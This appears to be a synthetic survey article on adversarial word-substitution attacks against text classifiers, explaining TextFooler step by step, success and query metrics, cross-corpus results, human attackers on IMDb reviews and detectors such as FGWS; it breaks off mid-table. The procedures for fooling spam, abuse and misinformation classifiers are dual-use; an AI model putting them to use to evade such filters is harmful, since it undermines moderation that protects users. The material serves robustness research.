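# Adversarial text attacks across datasets: when robustness findings from one corpus hold for others

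## How text attacks work and what a finding from one dataset claims

An adversarial text attack alters a text so that an automatic classifier gets its label wrong, although a human reader would still give it the same label as before. The altered text is called an adversarial example. Text classifiers are used to filter spam, flag abusive comments and separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) traces attacks on them back nearly twenty years, to spammers who evaded filters. Changing one word can be enough. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence when "Perfect" is replaced with "Spotless".

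Researchers run such attacks to find out how robust a classifier is. They test it on a corpus (or dataset), a collection of texts whose correct labels are known. They have relied heavily on a handful of these, above all film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Whether a result measured on film reviews also holds for news, encyclopaedia entries or legal texts depends on the exact claim being made.

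### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a classifier F that assigns a label to every text, and a function Sim that scores the likeness of two texts between 0 and 1. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, count x′ as a valid adversarial example for the original text x if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where ε is a minimum likeness that the experimenter sets beforehand. The inequality on the left compares the classifier's new answer with its old one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, require instead that the new answer differ from the correct label. For a text that the classifier had right to begin with, the two versions agree. For a text that it had wrong they do not: an edit that pushes the classifier from a wrong answer to the right one satisfies Jin and colleagues' inequality, while Li and colleagues' inequality holds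 before anyone has edited anything. Asthana and colleagues avoid the difficulty by attacking only texts that the classifier labels correctly.

The formula uses Sim, not a human reader, as a proxy for whether the correct label stays the same, and this proxy can be wrong. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. They replace the single similarity test with a goal and a list of constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling, and suspicion (whether a reader would notice tampering). Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's situation. A plagiarist trying to evade a checker needs correct grammar, while people who share an illegal PDF may not care if it has visible alterations.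 Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, is a word substitution attack, meaning it can only replace words, in this case with near-synonyms. It needs no access to the internals of the target classifier, the model under attack. It submits a text, which counts as one query, and receives a label and a confidence score.

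1. *Rank the words.* TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the original label falls. If the deletion alone changes the label, it adds the gain in confidence for the new label. It then sets aside stop words such as "the" and "when".
2. *List near-synonyms.* For the most important word it collects up to 50 neighbours from a table of word vectors built to place synonyms close together. Each neighbour must reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the original word.
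3. *Filter them.* A candidate must have the same part of speech as the word it replaces. The sentence that results must also stay close to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison.
4. *Replace.* If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

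Consider an invented review of eight words, "A slow film, but the ending is superb", with made-up scores throughout. A classifier with two labels rates it positive with confidence 0.88. Without "superb" the confidence drops to 0.41 and the label turns negative, so the importance score has both parts: (0.88 − 0.41) + (0.59 − 0.12) = 0.94. Without "ending" the confidence is 0.80, a score of 0.08. For "film" the score is 0.02, and for "slow" it is −0.05, because that word was pulling the other way. The remaining four are stop words. With ε at 0.80, the attack then goes like this:

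| Word | Candidate | Sentence similarity | Positive confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superbly | – | – | Dropped: an adverb |
| superb | lavish | 0.74 | – | Dropped: too unlike the original |
| superb | splendid | 0.95 | 0.71 | Label holds |
| superb | terrific | 0.93 | 0.58 | Label holds, lowest confidence: kept |
| ending | finish | 0.90 | 0.53 | Label holds |
| ending | finale | 0.89 | 0.39 | Label changes |
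| ending | conclusion | 0.92 | 0.46 | Label changes, highest similarity: chosen |

The result is "A slow film, but the conclusion is terrific", which the classifier labels negative. "Finale" would have lowered the positive score further, but when more than one substitute changes the label, TextFooler selects the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions, two for "superb" and three for "ending".

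Jin and colleagues describe the similarity filter in two ways. In their prose, the filter compares each candidate text with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares the candidate with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode's rule, several small changes can add up to a large one, so anyone repeating the experiment has to check which rule the program follows.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in step 1. With the ranking, the accuracy of one classifier on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words at random, it fell only to 68.3%.

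Real attacks show the same stepwise drop in confidence. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an IMDb review whose correct label was positive. Changing "great" to "smashing" lowered confidence in that label from 96.37% to 50.12%, and changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" lowered it to 15.88%. In a news item about an execution in Japan, replacing only "killer" with "slayer" changed the classifier's prediction from World to Sports. Unlike TextFooler, their attack has access to the target classifier's parameters.

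The *TextAttack* toolkit splits every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that generates possible changes, and a search method for choosing which changes to try. In TextFooler, the goal is to produce any wrong label, the constraints are the filters, the transformation is the near-synonym list, and the search goes word by word in order of importance. The split matters when comparing attacks because two with different names may differ in one part or in all four.

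### Success, accuracy, edits and queries

Four measures recur in this literature. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten texts correctly and an attack targets those eight. The review above is text 1.

| Text | Words | Words changed | Queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 14 | Label changed |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 22 | Label changed |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 45 | Label changed |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 80 | Label changed |
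| 5 | 50 | 5 | 140 | Label changed |
| 6 | 100 | 5 | 310 | Label changed |
| 7 | 12 | – | 60 | Attack failed |
| 8 | 40 | – | 190 | Attack failed |
| 9, 10 | 15, 30 | – | – | Wrong beforehand, not attacked |

The **attack success rate** is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label the attack changes, here 6 of 8, or 75%. **After-attack accuracy** is the classifier's accuracy on all the test texts after the attack. Only texts 7 and 8 are still labelled correctly, so it is 2 of 10, or 20%. If the attack targets only correctly labelled texts, the success rate equals the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, here (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%.

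That formula is a useful check because papers describe the denominator differently. Jin and colleagues define the success rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples. In one of their tests accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, so that definition would give a success rate of 96.5%. They report 95.8%, which matches the formula, so they evidently divided by the number of texts the classifier originally got right. Li and colleagues say they divide by "all texts attempted", but their figures also roughly fit the formula. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, divide by all perturbed texts. They drew those texts at random from the test set of a classifier that was 93.8% accurate, so it may have misclassified a few of them before they were perturbed.

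The **perturbation rate** of a text is the number of changed words divided by its length. For the six successful attacks it is 25%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 10% and 5%, an average of 13.3%. Pooling the words gives 19 changes in 208 words, or 9.1%. The two figures differ because the average over texts gives a short review as much weight as a long one, so the choice matters when a study compares corpora whose texts differ in length.

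A **query limit** caps how many times the attack may query the target classifier about one text. With a limit of 100, the same attack on the same classifier would fail on texts 5 and 6. The success rate would fall to 4 of 8, or 50%, and after-attack accuracy would rise to 40%. Published limits vary widely. Asthana and colleagues allow 500 queries per text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) sets a limit of 200 while training a classifier and 2,000 while evaluating it. Li and colleagues allow 50 queries per word, or 400 for the eight-word review. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, set no limit because real services differ in how many attempts they permit, and report the number of queries instead.

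### The corpora that recur

The corpora below differ in subject, length and what their labels mean. The average lengths come from Jin and colleagues, and the sizes of SST-2 and the abuse corpora come from Asthana and colleagues. The misinformation figures come from Przybyła and colleagues and count only training texts.

| Corpus | Texts | Labels | Length or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 words on average |
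| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 20 words |
| SST-2 | Short film-review texts | Positive, negative | 68,221 texts |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | Negative (1–2 stars), positive (4–5 stars) | 152 words |
| AG News | Titles and descriptions of news items | World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology | 43 words |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs derived from image captions | Second sentence follows, contradicts, or neither | 8 words |
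| Wikipedia Talk | Comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages | Toxic, non-toxic | 159,686 comments |
| Hatebase | Online comments | Toxic, non-toxic | 24,783 comments |
| Civil Comments | Comments from independent news sites | Toxic, non-toxic | 1,804,874 comments |
| Hyperpartisan news | News articles | Outlet rated hyperpartisan or not | 60,235 articles |
| Propaganda | Sentences from news articles | Propaganda technique present or not | 12,675 sentences |
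| Fact checking | Claims with evidence from Wikipedia | Evidence supports or refutes the claim | 172,763 pairs |
| Rumours | Twitter threads about six news events | Rumour or not | 8,694 threads |

Even a corpus's simple properties depend on how a study prepares the corpus. The average IMDb review has 215 words in Jin and colleagues' study, 208 in Li and colleagues', and 258 in Meng and Wattenhofer's, which truncated reviews longer than 600 words.

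The target classifiers are mostly older models. Some are recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and others use BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training. Przybyła and colleagues later added two versions of GEMMA, a larger language model. Attacks on these were often more successful than attacks on BERT, by up to 27%, so the larger models were not necessarily more robust in their tests.

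### Four kinds of claim

A study on one corpus can claim that attacks succeed at a certain rate, that one attack is stronger than another, that attackers behave in a certain way, or that a defence helps.

An attack's success rate depends on the corpus, the classifier and the limits placed on the attack. In the *TextAttack* tests, Morris and colleagues ran BAE, an attack that takes its replacement words from a language model, against BERT classifiers. It succeeded on 55.6% of IMDb reviews and 16.9% of AG News items. The IMDb figure comes from only 100 reviews, so its margin of error is about ten points either way, but the gap between the two corpora is far wider than that. Another attack, which searches with a method called particle swarm optimisation, succeeded on 100% of IMDb reviews and 79.4% of AG News items. The claim that these classifiers are easy to fool therefore still holds on news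 for the second attack, but barely holds for BAE.

The ranking of attacks can reverse between datasets even when every success rate stays high. In Asthana and colleagues' results, VIPER, which swaps characters for look-alikes, succeeds more often than TextFooler on IMDb (88% to 51%), but TextFooler succeeds more often on SST-2 (94% to 63%). Both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels, so a difference in subject cannot explain the reversal. Text length under a fixed query limit is a more likely cause, although the reported counts imply that the two attacks were run on different numbers of texts.

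Rankings are also unreliable when the attacks run under different constraints. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm, but that lead came from TextFooler's looser constraints. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints and attacked BERT on MR. The genetic algorithm had a success rate of 95.0%, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, but needed about forty times as many queries.

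Even under the same constraints, attack results depend on the corpus. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods on Yelp, MR and SNLI. In one setting against BERT, particle swarm optimisation had a success rate of 47.2% on Yelp, compared with 33.7% for a TextFooler-style word ranking. On MR, the rates were 21.8% and 17.0%. Particle swarm optimisation also needed about 20,000 queries per successful attack on Yelp, while word ranking needed 189. Yoo and colleagues recommend word ranking for long texts or tight query budgets, and either particle swarm optimisation or beam search (which carries several partly altered texts forward at once) otherwise. A claim that one attack is the strongest should therefore specify the text length and query budget.

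Some studies examine how human attackers behave, including which words they change and how many attempts they make. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to change words in IMDb reviews until a classifier gave the wrong answer. The participants succeeded on about half of the reviews and needed 10.9 queries on average. A success rate can be measured again on another corpus, but the behaviour observed in one corpus may not be possible in another. Film reviews usually contain words that express a verdict, such as "superb", and an attacker can look for them. That strategy doesn't apply to items labelled by topic, such as Business, because they have no verdict.

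The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training texts. Its benefit can depend on the corpus, the attack that supplied the examples and the attack the model later faces. It may also reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. In the *TextAttack* tests on SST-2, training a small LSTM against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

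Studies disagree about this defence even on the same corpus. Jin and colleagues trained BERT on MR with TextFooler's examples added, and its after-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues tried the same defence on MR and found no significant change in robustness, averaged over five training runs. They started from an already trained BERT, while Jin and colleagues report training it from scratch. A repeat on the same data that gets a different result is usually called a failed reproduction, while a replication tests the claim on new data. Until someone explains the disagreement on MR, a different result on news or legal text could come from the training procedure as easily as from the corpus.

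## How people attack movie reviews, and which of their habits may depend on the reviews

Programs carry out most word substitution attacks. Evidence on how people carry them out comes mainly from two studies of the same 170 IMDb reviews. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* measured how often people succeeded. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin examined the same edits to see which words people replaced, what they replaced them with, and where in the review they did so.

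### The experiment

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues recruited their 43 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker first did three exercises: writing a film review with a given sentiment, writing a review that would fool the classifier, and changing words in an existing review without any limits on the result. In the final task, they again changed words in existing reviews but had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They could replace words but not add or delete any. The target classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 model of the BERT family.

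The workers had more help than most real attackers would. After every round of changes, the interface showed the classifier's new prediction and confidence. It also coloured each word by its saliency, the change in the classifier's confidence when that word is replaced with an unknown token. Each worker received four reviews, shortest first, and had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes to each before moving on. Technical errors made two submissions unusable, leaving 170.

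The researchers then ran four algorithms, TextFooler, BAE, Genetic and SememePSO, on the same reviews. The previous section described the first two and the search methods used by the others. Genetic uses a genetic algorithm, and SememePSO combines particle swarm optimisation with replacements that share the original word's basic units of meaning.

Having to preserve meaning and grammar made the task much harder. The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could change words freely, but on only 48.8% in the final task. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

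A separate group of readers rated the sentiment of the altered reviews from 1 to 5. A review kept its sentiment if its average rating fell on the same side of 3 as its original label. The valid success rate is the share of attacked texts that both fool the classifier and keep their sentiment. It is calculated by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

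| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid success rate (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28.3% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 32.9% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35.3% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82.0% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92.4% |

The products are estimates because the researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. People fooled the classifier more often than Genetic and BAE did, but they no longer lead once readers check the sentiment. With 170 reviews, the human figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so it can't be distinguished from the figures for Genetic and BAE. TextFooler and SememePSO are far ahead of all three.

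The ratings may explain why people lost so many of their successes. The workers' successful edits moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler. The workers' unsuccessful edits moved it by 0.35 points and kept the sentiment 90% of the time. In many cases, then, the workers changed the classifier's answer by changing what the review said, so the new answer may be correct.

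Ratings of whole reviews can also hide a poor substitution. In a review that complained of "one of the dullest movies", a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", while TextFooler changed it to "neatest", which is closer to praise. Readers still gave TextFooler's version the lowest possible sentiment rating. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed raters the changed words themselves and estimated that far fewer of TextFooler's attacks were valid.

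People and algorithms differed less on other measures of quality. Among successful edits that preserved the review's sentiment, the human ones did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm. The workers introduced extra grammatical errors in 34.7% of reviews, compared with 22.4% for SememePSO, 37.1% for Genetic, 56.5% for TextFooler and 92.4% for BAE.

People did need far fewer queries than the automated attacks. Their successful, sentiment-preserving edits took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 293 for BAE, 515 for TextFooler, 3,558 for Genetic and about 141,000 for SememePSO. However, the human figure leaves out the queries that the interface used to colour the words. Colouring a review once takes roughly one query per word, or about 200 for an IMDb review of average length. If those queries count, people's advantage over BAE mostly disappears, but their advantage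 over Genetic and SememePSO remains. Because longer texts take more queries to colour, the human figure would leave out far more queries for a long legal judgment than for a two-line news item.

### Which words people chose

The 2022 analysis covers only edits that kept the review's sentiment, whether or not they fooled the classifier, so it leaves out about four in ten of the workers' edits that did fool it. The patterns it found therefore describe people's more careful edits. Its significance tests also treat word pairs from the same review as independent, which can make small differences look more certain than they are.

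| Attacker | Drop in log frequency | Effect size of the drop (d) | Distance between old and new word | Replaced words with sentiment | Substitutes with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |

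The distances are for successful edits only, and the other columns cover all edits in the analysis.

The clearest pattern is that all five attackers tended to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", but people did so much less. Word frequencies are given as natural logarithms, so a drop of 0.6 means the original word was typically about 1.8 times as common as its substitute. TextFooler's drop of 2.5 corresponds to a factor of about 12. The human drop differed significantly from every algorithm's. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

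Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin counted word frequencies in the classifier's training texts, which were film reviews. That is sensible for explaining the classifier's mistakes, but it makes the result depend on the corpus. Film reviewers write in everyday language, so the words that come to a crowdworker's mind are likely to be ones they use. In a corpus of academic articles, an everyday substitute for a technical term could be rarer than the term itself. The same habit of choosing everyday words would then produce a larger drop in frequency.

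Some of the largest frequency differences in the human edits have little to do with vocabulary, such as "i" changed to "i'am" and "this" with its comma removed. If a word count treats "this," and "this" as separate words, removing the comma changes the frequency of both. How much these differences matter therefore depends on how each study splits its texts into words.

### Why the algorithms' words are rarer

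Algorithms could favour rare words because such words confuse classifiers, or because lists of synonyms contain many of them. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) helps to separate these explanations with a baseline that replaced randomly chosen words with random synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. On IMDb, the resulting drop in word frequency had an effect size of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for PWWS, an attack that also uses WordNet but selects synonyms by their effect on the classifier.

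A large drop in word frequency can therefore occur without any search for the classifier's weak points. The words replaced by the random baseline occurred about 2,000 times in the training texts, averaged on a log scale, and most synonyms of such common words are bound to be rarer. People draw on their own vocabulary instead of a database, which may be enough to explain their smaller drop.

Rare words seem to cause some errors. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used random substitution to make two versions of each IMDb test review, one with a lower average word frequency and one with a higher one. Classifiers were less accurate on the lower-frequency versions. In a preliminary test, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as common as the original word, which made the attacks much weaker. The restriction also left fewer substitutes to choose from,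 so the test can't show how much of this weakening was due to frequency.

### Word frequency beyond film reviews

Algorithmic attacks also show the frequency pattern on news. Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks against BERT on 1,000 AG News items and 1,000 Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. They report how often the median original word and the median substitute occurred in the training texts.

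| Attack | AG News, original to substitute | Yelp, original to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 to 18 | 4,240 to 19 |
| PWWS | 889 to 24 | 5,715 to 13 |
| BAE | 617 to 4 | 4,601 to 44 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 to 344 | 4,521 to 3,398 |

The first three attacks replaced common words with very rare ones on both corpora. BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from a BERT language model, mostly avoided this, and its substitutions lowered the median word frequency by 41% on AG News and 25% on Yelp. BAE uses the same kind of model but sets a much stricter limit on how far the sentence may differ from the original. Hauser and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack's weaker limits let it find effective replacements without using words that are rare in the classifier's training data.

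The contrast between people and machines may therefore depend on which algorithms are compared. All four algorithms in the IMDb comparison relied on rarer words more than people did, but the comparison did not include BERT-Attack. If it had, people might not have had the smallest drop in word frequency. Nobody can tell from the existing figures, because Hauser and colleagues report medians on other corpora, while Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin report average logarithms on IMDb.

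The drop is larger on reviews for one attack and on news for another. TextFooler's median count fell by a factor of 223 on Yelp and 41 on AG News, while BAE's fell by a factor of 105 on Yelp and 154 on AG News. Raw counts also depend on how much training text a corpus contains.

Even two corpora of film reviews can give different results. In attacks on RoBERTa, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found similar effect sizes on IMDb (1.0 to 1.6) and SST-2 (0.9 to 1.4). When they left out substitutes that never occurred in the training texts, the range was still 0.9 to 1.3 on IMDb but only 0.4 to 0.6 on SST-2. Much of the SST-2 effect therefore came from words that were missing from its training texts. SST-2's texts are short, and even its common words have much lower counts than those in IMDb, so a synonym is more likely to be missing.

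Lu and colleagues ran six attacks on IMDb and AG News and found that 91.3% of the adversarial examples had a lower average word frequency than the original texts. They pooled the two corpora, so the figure could hide a difference between reviews and news.

Their analysis also covers sequences of words. For a text x of L words, they define

Φₙ(x) = (1 / (L − n + 1)) · Σ φ(gᵢⁿ),

where gᵢⁿ is the sequence of n words starting at position i, φ is the number of times that sequence occurs in the training texts, and the sum runs over every such sequence in x. With n = 1 this is the average word count, and with n = 2 it is the average count of neighbouring word pairs. The pair average fell in 93.5% of adversarial examples.

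A substitution can lower the average frequency of word pairs while raising the average frequency of single words. In one example, "stunning", with a count of 22, replaces "impressed", with a count of 6, but the counts of the two pairs containing the word fall from 4 and 1 to zero. People could also choose common words that form unfamiliar combinations. The 2022 analysis of human edits looked only at single words, so it does not rule this out.

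Attempts to detect attacks provide indirect evidence. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues designed a detector, FGWS, that replaces the rare words in a text with more common near-synonyms. If the classifier's confidence in its prediction then falls by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text as adversarial. In one example, the PWWS attack changed "smart" and "sweet" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", which made the classifier rate a favourable comment as negative. FGWS changed both words back, and the classifier again rated the comment positive, with 99.9% confidence.

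*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) compared this detector across corpora. The scores below are the percent chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary text, so 50 is no better than guessing. The target classifier is BERT.

| Attack | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 87.1 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
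| PWWS | 90.8 | 90.8 | 86.7 |
| BAE | 70.9 | 71.3 | 60.3 |

The detector did about as well on news as on long film reviews, and worse on short film reviews, though for all three attacks against RoBERTa it scored about six or seven points lower on news than on IMDb. Attack algorithms therefore rely on rare words outside film reviews too, and text length may affect this reliance more than subject does. BAE's edits were also much harder to detect than those of PWWS. Human edits would presumably be even harder to detect, since they lower word frequency only slightly, but none of these detection experiments included them.

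### Similarity and sentiment

People also tended to choose replacements close in meaning to the original word. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin measured this with word vectors, where a distance of 0 means the two words' vectors point in the same direction. Among successful edits, the average distance for humans was 0.52, which was lower than for TextFooler, BAE and SememePSO but higher than Genetic's 0.44. They note that Genetic finds its candidates in the same kind of vector space, which could give it an advantage on this measure.

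TextFooler also uses such vectors, but its average distance was 0.58, or a similarity of 0.42. According to Hauser and colleagues, the *TextAttack* version of TextFooler accepts only substitutes with a similarity of at least 0.5. The attack and the analysis must have used different vectors or looked words up differently, so small differences in this column deserve little weight. The column also omits about a quarter of the human word pairs, because at least one of the two words had no vector.

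The ranking changes again when whole texts are compared instead of single words. Among successful edits, BAE's altered reviews stayed closest to the originals, with an average distance of 0.022, followed by Genetic at 0.034 and people at 0.043. When its successful edits preserved the sentiment, BAE also changed the smallest share of words, 4.0% against 7.5% for people. An attacker can choose poor substitutes and still leave most of a long review intact.

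Film reviews may have made it easier for people to find close replacements. English has many words for good and bad, and people can swap one for another without changing the facts in a review. News items contain names, places and figures that have no synonyms, and a technical term in an academic article may have no substitute that a specialist would accept. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adequate replacements could be harder to find in journalistic or academic writing.

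The evidence that people target emotional words is weaker. Of the words they replaced, 22.9% had a sentiment value in a standard lexicon, compared with 21.8% for SememePSO and just under 20% for TextFooler and Genetic. The human share differed significantly only from BAE's 16.5%. The analysis does not establish that people sought out sentiment words, because it compares attackers only with one another and not with the share of such words in the reviews as a whole.

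The difference is larger for the replacement words. Of those people chose, 20.7% carried sentiment, significantly more than for TextFooler, Genetic and BAE but about the same as for SememePSO (20.8%). Some people replaced a word with its opposite, such as "best" with "worst" or "love" with "hate", in reviews that readers still judged to have kept their overall sentiment. This can happen when a review repeats its verdict in several places, but it would not work in a short text with one decisive word.

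A sentiment lexicon fits this experiment because sentiment is the label, but on news it would measure something else. A lexicon would probably list "killer" as negative, but in the news item that Meng and Wattenhofer attacked, the choice between the labels World and Sports depended on that word. An attacker searching for words that reveal the label would look for emotional words in a review and for the names of teams or companies in a news item. The lexicon would detect this strategy in reviews but miss it in news.

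Hauser and colleagues used a measure that works for any set of labels. For each word, they found the label whose texts used it most often, relative to the total number of words in those texts. On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler replaced were most typical of the correct label, but only 25% of its substitutes were. On Yelp, the figures were 73% and 45%. AG News has four labels and Yelp has two, so words chosen without regard to label would match the correct one about 25% of the time on AG News and 50% on Yelp. Applying this measure to human edits could show whether people look for words that reveal the label or for emotional words in general.

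### Position and highlighted words

People most often changed words near the beginning and end of a review, and so did TextFooler and SememePSO. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts, but neither algorithm processes a text from left to right. A simpler explanation for all three is that reviewers tend to state their verdict at the start or the end, so the words that most affect the classifier's output are there.

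Two other results count against that explanation. BAE also ranks words by their importance to the classifier, yet it spread its changes evenly over the review. When people changed a word, the effect on the classifier's confidence was about the same at the start, middle and end of the review. Changes at either end should have had a larger effect if verdicts there were especially important to the classifier. Genetic also spread its changes evenly, but this is weak evidence either way because it tends to select words with many synonyms.

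Colouring the words seems to have had only a modest influence. A word's saliency had almost no correlation with how early a worker replaced it (r = −0.05). Reviews in which people replaced words that were more salient on average were somewhat more likely to fool the classifier (r = 0.26), but this correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success. Within the sequence of changes, replacing more salient words went with a slightly larger fall in confidence (r = 0.12). Most of the fall came in the first six rounds.

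These correlations do not show what people would do without the colouring. Workers could switch it off, and the researchers did not know who used it. Any link between saliency and success could therefore come from the interface as well as from people's own judgement, and could reappear on any corpus where workers have the same help.

### Human attackers on other texts

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin acknowledge that their findings come from one corpus and from what was then the only dataset of human word-level attacks. They call for replications on other kinds of text, such as academic and journalistic writing. They also had no information about the workers' language proficiency or other abilities, so some of the patterns could be specific to them.

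No known study directly replicates the IMDb experiments, in which people attack a classifier by replacing words, on news, legal or academic texts. Studies of related tasks address different questions. *Challenge AI Mind* (2018) describes an earlier system in which crowdworkers produced and checked adversarial texts for classifiers. That system was meant to build varied test data, whereas the IMDb studies restricted people to single-word replacements so that their edits could be compared with those of algorithms.

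In *Triospect* (2026), five annotators edited 250 AI-written texts to test programs that detect such texts. Their instructions were to replace words with synonyms, change sentence structure and reorganise the logical flow of sentences within paragraphs, in equal proportion, and to alter more than half of each text. These edits can test a detector, but because the annotators were told what kinds of changes to make, the edits can't show which changes people would choose for themselves.

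In research on disguising an author's identity, writers choose their edits more freely. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) reviews experiments in which people deliberately altered their style and misled programs that identify authors. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that people disguising their style tend to use shorter sentences and simpler words. Simple words are usually common, which fits the small frequency drop in the IMDb edits. However, these writers could rephrase whole sentences, and they were trying to hide who wrote a text, not change its predicted topic or sentiment.

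### What the explanations predict

Most patterns in the IMDb edits have two possible explanations, one that would also apply when people edit other texts and one that would not. The link between salient words and success is an exception, because it may depend on the interface rather than the texts. The table lists what to expect under each explanation when people attack news and academic prose classified by topic. All the predictions are inferences from the studies above, not findings.

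| Pattern on IMDb | Possible explanation | Prediction for news | Prediction for academic prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drop in word frequency | People prefer substitutes about as common as the original | Small drop | Small drop |
| Small drop in word frequency | People's everyday vocabulary matches that of reviews | Somewhat larger drop | Much larger drop |
| Fairly close replacements | People judge meaning in context better than most algorithms do | Still closer than most algorithms | Still closer, if the attackers know the field |
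| Fairly close replacements | Reviews contain many words with easy synonyms | Advantage shrinks, especially for names | Advantage shrinks, with more failed attacks |
| Sentiment words among the edits | People look for words that reveal the label | Names and topic words; few sentiment words | Technical terms; few sentiment words |
| Sentiment words among the edits | People notice emotional words whatever the label | Emotional words, with little effect on the prediction | Few such words to change |
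| Changes near the start and end | Readers pay most attention there | Start and end again | Start and end again |
| Changes near the start and end | Reviewers put their verdict there | Wherever the topic is clearest, perhaps the opening | Wherever technical terms are concentrated |
| Salient words linked to success | The colouring guides people | Similar link with colouring, weaker without | Similar link with colouring, weaker without |

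Full-length articles would give a better test of position than AG News, whose short items leave little distance between the beginning and the end. The two explanations for word frequency can be separated by taking the same human edits and counting how often their words appear in the classifier's training texts and in a large sample of general English. If frequency drops a lot in the academic training texts but only a little in general English, people still choose common words, but those words are rare in the academic corpus.

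## Text length, edit limits and query limits

IMDb contains full film reviews, which are longer than most texts in this literature. A longer text gives an attacker more words to choose from, and allows more edits if the edit limit is a percentage of the words. But the attack also needs more queries to find out which words matter. Whether long texts are easier or harder to attack therefore depends on whether the attacker reaches the edit limit or the query limit first.

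### How the limits scale with length

Suppose an attacker follows TextFooler's procedure but may change at most 10% of the words and make at most 500 queries per text. Ranking the words takes one query per word, plus one more, and each word to be replaced has up to 50 candidates. The table shows the resulting numbers for a text of average length in MR, AG News, IMDb and a corpus of real and fake news articles.

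| Words in the text | Edits allowed | Queries to rank the words | Queries left for substitutes | Words with all 50 candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 21 | 479 | 9 |
| 43 | 4 | 44 | 456 | 9 |
| 215 | 21 | 216 | 284 | 5 |
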